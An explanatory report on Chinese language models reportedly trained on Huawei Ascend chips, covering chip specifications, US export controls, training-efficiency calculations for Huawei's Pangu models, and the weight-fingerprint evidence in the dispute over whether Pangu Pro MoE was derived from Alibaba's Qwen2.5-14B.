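# Chinese AI models trained on Huawei Ascend chips: Pangu, iFlytek Spark and others

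## What it means to train a model on Ascend chips

Ascend is a line of AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Huawei calls them neural processing units (NPUs), and they do the same work as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Since January 2024, several Chinese developers, including Huawei, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the state-owned carrier China Telecom, have announced large language models that they say they trained on Ascend. That would be unusual, since *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The announcements raise the questions of which models were really trained on Ascend and how an outsider could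 tell.

### The chips, their software and the export controls

Most of the training runs in this report used the Ascend 910B (2022) or the 910C (2024), which combines two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Blablová and Rahman list a peak speed of 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the 910B and 752 trillion for the 910C, compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100 and 2,250 trillion for its later B200. The 910B figure varies with the version of the chip. *MindVL* (2025), which describes training a model for text and images on Ascend, gives 400 and 376 trillion for two versions, while *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 295 trillion. Efficiency is calculated by dividing by the peak speed, so it depends on which figure is used.

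Two layers of Huawei software sit on top of the chip. The lower layer, CANN, compiles a model's operations for the chip, manages memory and handles traffic between chips, roughly as Nvidia's CUDA toolkit does for Nvidia's chips. Developers build and train models in the upper layer, MindSpore, a counterpart of PyTorch. CANN appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA, and according to Blablová and Rahman, developers often complain of bugs, crashes and thin documentation. *MindVL* similarly reports that CANN covers the core functions but lacks many rarer operations and third-party tools, and that simple ports of CUDA-based frameworks run slowly. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their training code across.

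Developers put up with this largely because of US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, cut off China's access to Nvidia's A100 and H100, and it later blocked the slower versions that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). The US government relaxed the rules for one powerful chip, the H200, in January 2026. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and the Chinese government was also restricting imports. Another US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licenses for chips bound for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting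 GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Chinese developers can pre-train strong models on Ascend, these controls hinder them less than the US government intends.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The word "trained" can refer to two different stages. In pre-training, which comes first and uses by far the most computing power, a model starts from random numbers and learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training, which is usually much smaller, then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason or act as an agent. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference and does not change the model.

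Headlines tend to blur these stages. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported a June 2026 announcement by the Shenzhen government that a team had post-trained the model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated every parameter, so this was training in the full sense, but it started with a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, covered the same event and noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training. Later that month, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Huawei and iFlytek had both announced such runs well before then, so whether the claim is true depends on which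 models count as "top". China Telecom has since announced another.

A model's size can refer to its total parameters or its active parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense model, every token uses all of them. In a mixture of experts (MoE), many layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few. The parameters that a token uses are the active parameters. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which has 46.7 billion parameters but only 12.9 billion active ones, because each token uses 2 of the 8 experts in a layer. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active.

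An MoE model takes little computation for its size, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, while the memory it occupies depends on the total. But it adds traffic between chips, since the experts are spread across many of them and every token has to be sent to the right ones and back.

### Why pre-training is harder than inference

In each step of pre-training, groups of chips take different batches of text and run them through copies of the model, which is called the forward pass. They then compare the predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and compute a gradient for every parameter, which measures how a small change to that parameter would alter the error. The groups must combine their gradients before the chips can update the weights and start the next step, so that all copies of the model stay identical.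 A long run repeats this process many thousands of times.

The links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia's links are faster, though it is unclear by how much. *MindVL* lists 64 gigabytes per second between 910B cards, against 400 to 600 over Nvidia's NVLink. Blablová and Rahman list 392 for the 910B and 900 for Nvidia's H100. To speed up these links, Huawei built CloudMatrix384, a machine that connects 384 Ascend chips over its own fast network. A pre-training run on thousands of chips still has to send data between these machines.

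Waiting is the second problem. The groups combine their results at every step, so all the chips wait for the slowest one, and a failed chip halts the run until engineers replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the weights. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a server with eight chips loses one every seven or eight months, and a cluster of 6,000 loses more than three a day. Blablová and Rahman describe China's domestic supply of AI chips as high in defects, which they say makes large-scale training much more difficult, though not impossible. In inference, a failure affects only the requests on the machines involved, and the other copies of the model keep running. Training an MoE model can involve waiting even when no chip has failed, because the router may send too many tokens to one expert and the chip that holds it falls behind.

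Training also needs far more memory than inference. Inference only has to hold the weights, at two bytes each or less, and a cache for the text in progress. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also keeps the gradient and several running values used by the update rule. For a model with 718 billion parameters, that is 11.5 terabytes, or the memory of about 180 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each. The weights alone, at two bytes each, take 1.4 terabytes and fit on 23. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, most of which inference can discard as it goes. Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, saved memory by recomputing some of these results when the backward pass needed them, which adds arithmetic, and by moving others to the host computer's memory, which requires extra data transfers.

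Numerical error is another problem. Chips do most of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. A slight rounding fault in one operation may never show in a single answer. But each training step builds on the weights left by the last, so a small bias can accumulate for weeks before the loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) drifts or jumps. Teams that move to a new chip look for such faults by comparing results. *MindVL* reports a test that ran hundreds of identical inputs through its Ascend training code and a reference version, and found average differences within five thousandths. It also compares training on the same data in its own framework and in others from the Nvidia ecosystem. The loss curves ran close together, and benchmark scores differed by no more than 1.5 points. This is decent evidence that the code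 is right, but weaker evidence about a pre-training run on trillions of tokens, where an error has far longer to build up.

Training is easier than inference for Ascend chips in one respect, because it depends less on how fast they can read memory. The Pangu Team simulated both for thousands of possible model designs and found that arithmetic speed tends to limit training, while memory speed tends to limit inference. A 910B can perform about 235 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip must apply each weight to a couple of hundred tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training easily does this because it processes huge batches of text, but inference often doesn't because the model produces one token at a time for each user. Weak memory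 bandwidth therefore hurts inference most, while weak links between chips and unreliable chips hurt pre-training most.

Many Chinese companies have divided their hardware between training and inference. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, have talked about using Huawei chips for inference and keeping their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

### How to measure a training run

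A simple rule gives the arithmetic that a training run requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 counts operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four, because it calculates how both the weights and the inputs of each layer affect the error. The rule is accurate enough for most pre-training, but it underestimates the total for very long documents because it leaves out part of the computation that relates distant words to each other, which grows with the length of the text.

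Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) compares the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to train a model with the number the hardware could theoretically perform in the same time. FLOPs are the kind of arithmetic that models use.

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

If a model with 10 billion active parameters processed 2 million tokens per second on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 trillion operations per second, its MFU would be 30%.

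The rest of the peak goes to waiting, communication, slow memory and the recomputation described above, which MFU excludes by design. No large run comes near 100%. MFU also depends on which peak is used to calculate it. With 295 trillion operations per second, the lowest of the 910B figures, the same imaginary run would score 41% at the same training speed. An MFU is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the chip version and the peak.

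Outsiders can also use the two formulas to check whether a developer's published figures for active parameters, training tokens, number of chips and training duration are consistent. For example, at 2 million tokens per second, the made-up model would need 58 days to train on 10 trillion tokens.

### Grades of evidence

Company statements are the most common evidence that a model was trained on Ascend chips, and the weakest. They may name the chips and how many were used, but they usually include nothing that anyone could test. A claim of training on "domestic compute" does not necessarily refer to Ascend. According to Hugging Face, Baidu has trained on its own Kunlun chips, and Ant Group on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Ascend chips are not purely Chinese either. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million dies for the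 910B, which reached Huawei through shell companies.

A technical report with measurements is considerably stronger evidence than a press release. It can include the number of chips, the tokens per second, the MFU, the loss over the course of the run and an account of what went wrong. The developer is still the only source for this information, but a detailed report is harder to invent, and readers can apply the kind of check described above to its figures.

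Some developers also release the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Outsiders can then test its performance and compare its weights with those of other models for signs of a shared origin, which is how the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen began. They cannot tell from the weights alone which chips the developer used for training, because the weights are just numbers, and a model trained on either Nvidia or Ascend chips will run on the other after conversion.

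The best evidence would be training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) that outsiders can examine. A series of checkpoints beginning near the random start would show how the model developed, which would make it very hard to pass off another company's model as one trained from scratch. An outside team with the same data could also resume training from one checkpoint and see whether the loss follows the published curve. This would be better evidence of how the model was trained than of which chips were used, because a correct run on Nvidia chips should produce nearly the same curve. Better evidence of the hardware would be machine records, such as step times, chip failures and restarts, or direct access to the cluster.

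In late November 2026, China Telecom livestreamed the control screens of a training run for three days, showing the live status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This is much stronger evidence than a press release that a large Ascend cluster was running. An outsider would still need the logs and checkpoints of the whole run to connect the cluster to a particular finished model.

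## Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE training runs

In spring 2025 Huawei published technical reports on two language models, Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE, including measurements of their training. Huawei had already trained large models on its own chips, including PanGu-Σ, a model with 1.085 trillion parameters that it trained on the older Ascend 910 in 2023.

### The dense model

*Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, April 2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters and 94 layers. Huawei pre-trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend NPUs. Each chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, which is consistent with the Ascend 910B. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.07 × 10^25 operations.

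No single chip can hold such a model, so the team spread each copy over 64 chips and ran 128 copies side by side. Within a copy, the layers form eight stages, and text passes through them as on an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them, and the early ones run out of work at the end. With p stages and n small batches per step, the chips stand idle for this share of the time:

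idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

The chips were initially idle about 30% of the time. The team then gave each chip six small slices of the model instead of one large one, so that work reached the last stage sooner, and the idle share fell to 6.8%. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was then about 43%. Merging separate operations into single programs, some of which send data while they calculate, raised it to over 52%. At that efficiency, the run would take between 73 and 98 days, depending on which of the published peak speeds for the 910B is right.

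The team's other problem was loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training loss that can permanently damage a model. These spikes are common in large training runs on any hardware, and the team blamed the depth of its model, not the chip. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running set of values for every token, and over 94 layers these additions can build up and make the gradients fluctuate.

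Most models rescale the input to each layer's components to a standard size. In a method it calls depth-scaled sandwich normalization, Huawei's team also rescaled each component's output before adding it to the component's original input. The initial scaling factor was proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so that early in training all the layers together contribute about as much as one layer would without the factor. The team also drew the random starting weights from a range almost nine times narrower than a common recipe prescribes.

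Smaller experiments support both changes. The team trained two versions of a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, and only the version with the standard design had loss spikes. In a thin 94-layer model, rescaling the outputs without the depth factor left some spikes, and adding the factor removed them. The narrower starting weights raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.3% to 50.2% after 102 billion tokens. *Pangu Ultra* also includes the loss curve for the full run, which has no spikes. The published batch sizes imply about 1.7 million steps, so the curve is good evidence that numerical faults did not build up.

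The benchmark scores are less convincing. The team reports that the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with about 29% as much training compute, but some margins are implausibly large. On RACE-High, a reading test, Pangu Ultra scored 97.0 before post-training, while the three other models compared scored between 50 and 57. On DROP, another reading test, it scored 61.0 while the others scored over 80. Test questions in the training data, or a different way of running the tests, would explain this pattern better than reading skill would.

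### Choosing a design by simulation

The team first chose the number of experts for Pangu Ultra MoE, the 718-billion-parameter model from May 2025, by testing models of about 20 billion parameters. With the same computation per token, 256 experts gave a lower loss than 64 or 128, and 512 were hardly better than 256.

Huawei chose the rest of the design with a simulator, because training many large candidates would have cost too much. Roughly 10,000 configurations fit the target of about 700 billion parameters and a rule of thumb for the ratio of depth to width. For each one, the simulator added up the time 910B chips would need for calculations, memory access and communication between chips. It also tried different ways of dividing the model among the chips.

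The winning design has 61 layers, 256 experts in each MoE layer and a hidden size (the number of values that represent a token between layers) of 7,680. In simulated training it was nearly 15% faster than the same design with 66 layers. DeepSeek-V3 has the same number of layers and experts and a hidden size of 7,168, so the search mostly adjusted a known design. The greater width suits Ascend chips, which are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network speed, because wider layers do more arithmetic for each byte they move.

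The team checked the simulator against two real runs. For a 4.2-billion-parameter model on 128 NPUs, it predicted 3.03 seconds per step, and the actual time was 3.40. For Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 NPUs, it estimated 15.49 seconds against a measured 17.20, an accuracy of about 90%. The team ran the second simulation after training, so it was not a forecast. Both estimates were too low because the simulator assumes that work is perfectly balanced and that communication never delays the chips. These errors have little effect on the ranking of designs if the real delays slow them all about equally.

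The team also made the matrix dimensions multiples of 256. An Ascend chip's Cube Unit, which multiplies matrices, processes them in blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into these blocks, the chip pads the incomplete ones and wastes computation on the padding. Multiples of 16 would be enough on a single chip, but training splits the matrices among several. A dimension of 256 can be split into 8 pieces of 32 or 16 pieces of 16, and every piece still fills whole blocks.

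### Keeping the chips busy

Communication between experts was the first bottleneck. Each layer's 256 experts sit on 32 chips in four servers, and each token goes to eight experts. Sending a separate copy to each expert can put eight copies of a token on the slow links between servers. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a two-stage method in which chips first send each token once to each of the other three servers. Each server then selects the tokens meant for its own experts and distributes them over its faster internal links.

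The team scheduled most of the remaining communication to run during computation. A chip works on several small batches in turn, so it can calculate the backward pass of one while it exchanges tokens for the forward pass of another. It can also postpone calculating the gradients of the expert weights, which the rest of the backward pass doesn't depend on, until it would otherwise be idle. The team reports that 95% of the communication between chips overlapped with computation.

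Memory was the next constraint. During the backward pass, Huawei's team recomputed only results that take up a lot of memory but are quick to compute, such as the copies of tokens sorted by expert. A common approach is to recompute whole layers. The team moved some of the slower-to-compute results to the host computer and fetched them back shortly before the chip needed them.

Uneven load among the experts was harder to fix. Some developers cap the number of tokens each expert accepts and let the rest skip it. In Huawei's tests, this raised the loss, and the share of skipped tokens grew from about 6% in the 20-billion-parameter model to 8% in the full-sized one. Another method adds a penalty to the training loss when the router favors some experts, but a strong penalty also made the model worse at predicting text. The team used a mild penalty and moved experts between chips during training.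 A planning program predicted each expert's load from recent steps and searched for a more even arrangement. The chips then exchanged the experts' weights and the optimizer's running values before the next forward pass. The team credits this method with cutting the imbalance between chips by 80–90% and raising MFU by a relative 10%. It lists this MFU gain separately from the gains below.

| Change added | Cumulative gain | Resulting MFU |
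|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Faster instructions from the host computer | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Merged operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The published figures are the gains and the first and last MFU, and the three values between are calculated from them. Work on the host computers, whose ordinary processors send instructions to the NPUs, brought as large a gain as the memory savings. If a host is slow to issue the next instruction, its NPUs sit idle and the rest of the cluster has to wait for them. These delays occur at random on different servers, so in a large cluster some server is often late. The team removed points at which the NPUs had to wait for each other and tied processes to fixed processor cores.

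### Checking the speed

With these changes, training speed rose from 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 NPUs to 1.46 million on about 6,000. Speed per chip rose by roughly 60%, from about 150 to 240 tokens per second, which is consistent with the gain in MFU.

The measured step time provides a second check on the reported speed. The team split each copy of the model over 128 chips, so 6,144 chips would hold 48 copies. The reported idle shares in the pipeline, 18.98% before slicing and 10.49% after, both imply 64 small batches per copy in each step, and each batch holds two sequences. If a sequence is 4,096 tokens long, as in most of the dense model's run, a step covers 25.2 million tokens. At 17.2 seconds per step, that gives 1.46 million tokens per second, which matches the reported speed. The match is good evidence that the figures come from a real run.

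The MFU of 30% is harder to reproduce. With 39 billion active parameters, processing 1.46 million tokens per second requires each chip to perform about 57 trillion operations per second. That is 19% of the lowest published peak for the 910B (295 trillion) and 15% of the more common figure (376 trillion). The team may have counted operations that the simple rule omits, especially those for attention, which relates the words of a text to each other. It gives neither its count nor the peak it used. The 60% gain in speed doesn't depend on either, but the 30% is not safely comparable with other developers' figures.

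At 1.46 million tokens per second, training on a hypothetical 10 trillion tokens would take 79 days and about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, assuming nothing broke. If three chips failed each day and each failure stopped training for half an hour, the run would take about five days longer.

Huawei did not report how often chips failed. The implementation section of *Pangu Ultra MoE* covers data quality and the mix of examples for post-training, but gives no token count or run length. The appendices contain only a list of contributors and sample answers, and the paper has no loss curve for the full-sized model. It is therefore strong evidence that Huawei could run this training at the stated speed, but much weaker evidence of how reliably the cluster ran for months.

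Huawei published a second report on the model at the end of May. *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践* (赵, 2025), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reported that MFU had risen from 30% to 41% on a cluster of about 10,000 cards. Huawei had also moved the reinforcement learning part of post-training to its CloudMatrix384 machines. The article gives the size of the training data as more than "18TB", which could mean 18 trillion tokens or 18 terabytes of text. Pre-training took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations if it means tokens, or about a quarter of that if it means terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token.

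### Results, released weights and later models

The finished model performed about as well as DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. In Huawei's comparison from May 2025, Pangu Ultra MoE led on seven of twelve benchmarks, R1 led on three, and they tied on two. Most differences were small. Pangu scored 81.3% to R1's 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and 64.3% to R1's 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Huawei tested the model itself, and outsiders could not verify the scores at the time.

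Huawei released the weights of openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1 on 15 October 2025. 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), a notice on Huawei's Ascend developer site, states that Huawei trained the model on Ascend and explains how to run it on at least 32 cards. Anyone with enough hardware can now test the model, although version 1.1 may differ from the version Huawei tested in May.

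Huawei has since disclosed the token counts of two more models. *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, the first model's description, lists 74 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and 24 trillion tokens of pre-training data. This model keeps the dense model's depth-scaled normalization. The second, openPangu-2.0-Pro, has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on about 34 trillion tokens. According to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026), Huawei has released the weights, the code for running the model and a technical report, and says it did all the pre-training on 910B chips. By Huawei's account, its 718-billion-parameter model was already an open model above 500 billion parameters pre-trained entirely on such chips, although the article suggests that openPangu-2.0-Pro would be the first.

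Huawei also plans to release its pre-training and post-training code, according to AI-RADAR's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0*. Outsiders with Ascend chips could use it to measure the training speed themselves.

The disclosed figures give these totals for pre-training:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10^25 |
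| Pangu Ultra MoE | 39 billion | 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 15 billion | 24 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Pangu Ultra, the model from April 2025, used the most computing power, nearly three times as much as openPangu-2.0-Pro, because it is dense. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, the American AI company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. That limit is about nine times the total for Pangu Ultra and 27 times the total for openPangu-2.0-Pro. Because it is an upper limit, the real gap to many of those Claude models is smaller.

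## The allegation that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model than Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later a group called HonestAGI published an analysis of the weights. The group concluded that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than training it from random starting weights. Huawei denied this the next day.

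### What Huawei said it had trained

*Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes an MoE model with 72 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active. The team reports pre-training it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend NPUs. That comes to roughly 1.3 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the total for Pangu Ultra. The reported layout implies 40 chips per copy of the model, which is consistent with the reported total, since 4,000 chips would hold exactly 100 copies.

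The report gives less detail on other points than Huawei's reports on the two larger models. The team gives a 35% relative gain in MFU but not the MFU itself, so readers cannot work out how long the run took. At an MFU of 30%, it would have taken between 32 and 47 days, depending on the chip's peak speed. The report lists that peak as 256 trillion operations per second, which is lower than any other published figure for the 910B and the same as Huawei gave for the original Ascend 910 in 2019.

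The model's main novelty is how it assigns tokens to experts. Each layer has 64 experts in eight groups of eight, plus four shared experts that every token uses. The router scores all 64 and picks the highest-scoring one in each group. If each group has its own chip, every chip does the same amount of work for every token. Ordinary routing picks the eight highest-scoring experts regardless of group. When the team simulated this with random choices for 16 tokens over eight chips, the load was almost always uneven. The drawback of grouping is that a token can never use two experts from the same group, even if those two suit it best.

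Outside the experts, the design is conventional. The model has 48 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and its attention mechanism has 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Qwen2.5-14B has the same four dimensions. Huawei's team says it simulated many candidate shapes and chose this one for fast inference on two Ascend products. The match could be innocent, since developers often reuse proven shapes, but copying weights across directly would also require it. The team describes its pre-training data, learning rates and hardware, but not how it set the starting weights.

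### How the fingerprint works

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, made HonestAGI's case with a weight fingerprint, a statistic computed from a model's weights that is meant to show whether it descends from another model. For each layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the entries in each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. A 48-layer model therefore gives four curves of 48 points each, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last.

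The authors then shifted and scaled every curve so that it had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and compared matching curves from two models:

correlation = average over all layers of (scaled spread in model A × scaled spread in model B)

The result is 1 if the two curves have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927.

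The calculation reduces the 26 million weights in a query matrix to a single number, so two models could have identical curves without having one weight in common. The result therefore does not mean that 93% of the weights agree.

To judge whether 0.927 is high, Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also looked at the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately after attention and which an MoE model divides among its experts. These curves were very similar for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, but clearly different for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, an MoE model also from Alibaba. Yoon and colleagues show plots for the feed-forward weights but give no correlations. The paper is careless in places, putting Pangu's training data at 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

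Yoon and colleagues believe that Huawei used upcycling, a way of building an MoE model from a trained dense one. The developer keeps the attention matrices, copies the dense model's feed-forward weights into the experts, adds a new router and continues training so that the experts diverge. Alibaba did this openly with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which it built from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues found that the attention curves of those two models remained very similar.

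Upcycling would therefore explain why the attention curves match, but Pangu Pro MoE would have needed a more complicated version. Each of its experts has 1,344 internal units, while the feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-14B has 13,824, which is not a multiple of 1,344. Building the experts from that block would have required selecting or duplicating parts of it.

### Huawei's denial and an anonymous account

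Huawei's research division Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It also called the model the first large one built entirely on Ascend chips. This seems to conflict with Huawei's April report on Pangu Ultra, unless the translation lost a qualification. The news site The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had since disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, but that an archived copy survived.

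Some of the code that Huawei released with the model carried an Alibaba copyright notice. Yicai Global reported the lab's statement that it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is weak evidence that the model's weights were derived from Qwen's, because a team that trained its own weights from scratch could easily have started with Alibaba's code. Model code only specifies which calculations to perform, and open-source licenses commonly allow anyone to reuse such code if they keep the notice.

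By 6 July an anonymous post titled *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The sorrow of Pangu", was circulating on Chinese forums. The writer claims to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab, and offers details of its departments and of working weekends in Suzhou as proof. The writer accuses colleagues of retraining other companies' models and presenting the results as Pangu. The allegation is unverified, and the details show at most that the writer knew the lab.

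The writer supports Huawei on the question of hardware. According to the post, Huawei trained its large models mainly on Ascend chips, first the 910A and later the 910B. One of its labs also had many Nvidia cards and trained on them before moving to Ascend.

According to the post, the team also reused its own weights, enlarging a dense model with 71 billion parameters into its first dense model with 135 billion. (This may not be Pangu Ultra, which is the same size but which Huawei says started from random weights.) The post adds that the team removed the experts from a 38-billion-parameter MoE model to get a dense one with 13 billion, and that it tried and failed to train a 230-billion-parameter model from scratch.

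According to the post, the team also replaced the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, in the 135-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on at least another trillion tokens. If this is accurate, Huawei already knew how to replace a trained model's tokenizer, so the difference between the tokenizers of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B is weaker evidence that the models have separate origins.

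### Could unrelated models score as high?

The twelve-model comparison is a poor baseline for the 0.927 because most of those models differ from Qwen2.5-14B in depth, width or both. When two models had different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues had to stretch the shorter curve to the length of the longer one, which can make a match less clear. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B have the same number of layers, so their curves needed no stretching.

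A shared training recipe could also produce similar curves. Some developers set the range of a layer's starting weights according to its depth, and the learning rate and other settings influence how large the weights grow. Values in neighboring layers also tend to rise and fall together, so the curves contain less information than 48 separate measurements would. Two curves that both rose toward the last layer would correlate strongly for that reason alone.

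In Yoon and colleagues' own results, correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which they describe as natural variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. If they are right, a shared method can give two models a correlation almost as high as Pangu's.

A control group of models with 48 layers, the same width and a similar recipe, each trained from its own random start, would separate the two explanations. The score of 0.927 would be strong evidence of copying if pairs of these models scored around 0.5, but very weak evidence if they scored around 0.9.

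In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) tried to account for this problem when they built a tool for checking where a model comes from. The tool combines four statistics, including HonestAGI's, and shows the typical scores of unrelated models beside each result. Its reference collection includes a deliberately hard case, OpenLLaMA, which was trained independently but has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama. On real models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging for the four statistics combined, but they do not show how well HonestAGI's works alone, and Bin Adil and Aamir did not test Pangu Pro MoE.

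### A test of the individual weights

The weights of both models were public, although Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the calculations during the dispute. In August 2025, Zhang, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tested the two models in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* by looking for a correspondence between individual weights, whereas HonestAGI had compared only their spread.

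The test begins with the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Both models use lists of 5,120 numbers, and their tokenizers share 101,486 tokens. Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists for these tokens into the other's. Independently trained models learn many of the same relationships between words, so a rotation can bring their tables somewhat closer together. But the 17th number in one model's lists has no particular counterpart in the other's, so the rotation has to mix all the positions. If one model descends from the other, each position still has its counterpart, and the rotation is close to a simple reordering.

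Zhang measured how close it was with a trace, T, the sum of the rotation's entries at the matched positions. A perfect reordering would give 5,120, and this pair gave 3,862. The following bound estimates how likely such a trace is for unrelated models, where n is the length of the lists:

p ≤ n! × exp(−T² ÷ 2)

The factor n! (n factorial), the number of possible reorderings, corrects for picking the best one. With n = 5,120, the bound falls below 1 only when the trace exceeds about 278. At a trace of 3,862, the bound is about 10^-3,222,000. Zhang warns that rounding errors make such extreme values unreliable and that the true probability is much larger, though still tiny. The formula assumes that every rotation is equally likely for unrelated models.

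Pairs with a known history are a better guide than the probability. Working backwards from Zhang's published values gives these traces:

| Pair | Relationship | Trace as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | Post-training | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE | Disputed | 75% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Continued pre-training | 71% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycling | 63% |
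| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base | Unrelated | 6% at most |

Pangu Pro MoE matches Qwen2.5-14B slightly better than Alibaba's openly upcycled model matches its parent. Zhang also found strong matches in the attention matrices and the shared experts, and concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B.

Zhang also ran the kind of control that HonestAGI's comparison lacked. It used four small models with the same architecture and training settings, each combining one of two datasets with one of two random initializations. Models with the same initialization matched even when trained on different data, while those with different initializations did not match even when trained on the same data. This is good evidence that training two models the same way doesn't by itself produce a match, although the models had only 291 million parameters and were trained on at most 12 billion tokens.

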